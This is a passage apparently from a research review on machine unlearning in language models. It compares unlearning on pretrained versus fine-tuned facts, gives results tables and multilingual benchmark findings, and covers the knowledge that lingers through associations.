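Deeb and Roger's results on implanted birthdays suggest that unlearning may look more thorough on implanted facts than on facts from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, most multilingual experiments may overestimate how much unlearning removes, because they implant their facts by fine-tuning. But this comparison rests on a single implanted dataset, and birthdays differ from the other facts in more than how the model learned them.

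In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on the same English-language facts. They collected 28,600 facts that Llama-3.1-8B already knew and fine-tuned a copy of the model on all of them. They then applied the same unlearning methods to both versions, using facts about cities. The table shows the share of its accuracy that each version lost after gradient ascent, calculated from a judge model's scores.

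| Facts to forget | Version of the model | Accuracy lost on forgotten facts | Accuracy lost on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Pretrained | 37% | 20% |
| Rare | Fine-tuned | 34% | 2% |
| Popular | Pretrained | 12% | 10% |
| Popular | Fine-tuned | 70% | 36% |

In the pretrained version, unlearning popular facts affected those facts little more than the ones the model was supposed to keep. Fine-tuning made unlearning more selective for both kinds of fact, although unlearning popular facts still did a lot of damage.

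After unlearning, the pretrained version's word-overlap score on the popular facts rose from 0.77 to 0.92, but the judge's accuracy score for the same facts fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude from the higher overlap that unlearning acted as extra practice. A likelier explanation is that the model's answers moved closer in wording to the short reference answers while some became wrong.

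The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In Gemma-7B, gradient difference removed 63% of the accuracy on popular facts from the pretrained version but only 2% from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned versions also aren't quite like models with implanted facts, because their fine-tuning covered facts they already knew. So the study shows that the way a model learned a fact can change the result a great deal, but it doesn't establish the direction of the change.

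A fact's popularity may matter even more across languages, because a well-known fact probably appears in training text in many languages. Unlearning it in English may therefore leave other ways to retrieve it.

Among the multilingual studies that use real facts, Choi and colleagues relied on facts their small models had already learned, while Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on the answers. Shao and colleagues chose events that happened after the release of Llama 3.1, such as Hurricane Helene, and trained the model on them in ten languages. When they wanted forgetting in one language to spread to all the others, none of the six unlearning methods they tried achieved it. Forgetting also spread to other languages when they wanted to remove a fact in only one.

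Their benchmark is still useful for testing how precisely a method removes knowledge, because it pairs each fact to be forgotten with a similar one that the model should keep. A model that forgets the damage caused by Hurricane Helene should still know about Hurricane Milton. Shao and colleagues found that models could do well on a general multilingual test while losing much of their knowledge of these similar facts.

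Unlearning can suppress direct recall of a fact but leave associations from which someone could still deduce it. *ShadowBench* (2026) found this after using NPO with a KL term to make Qwen3-8B forget public figures from technology, sports and entertainment. Accuracy on its tests of those associations ranged from 37% to 90%. Hazardous knowledge poses the same problem, because a model may be able to work out a dangerous answer from ordinary chemistry or biology. Bronec and Helcl therefore think that training a model to refuse may still be appropriate for such knowledge, even though it leaves the knowledge in place.

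The most informative experiment would control the pretraining text, as Oji and colleagues did for Persian. An experimenter could choose the languages in which each fact appears, make the model unlearn the fact in one of them, and then try to reteach it in another. However, a model that researchers can afford to train from scratch would probably be much smaller than those in the unlearning studies.
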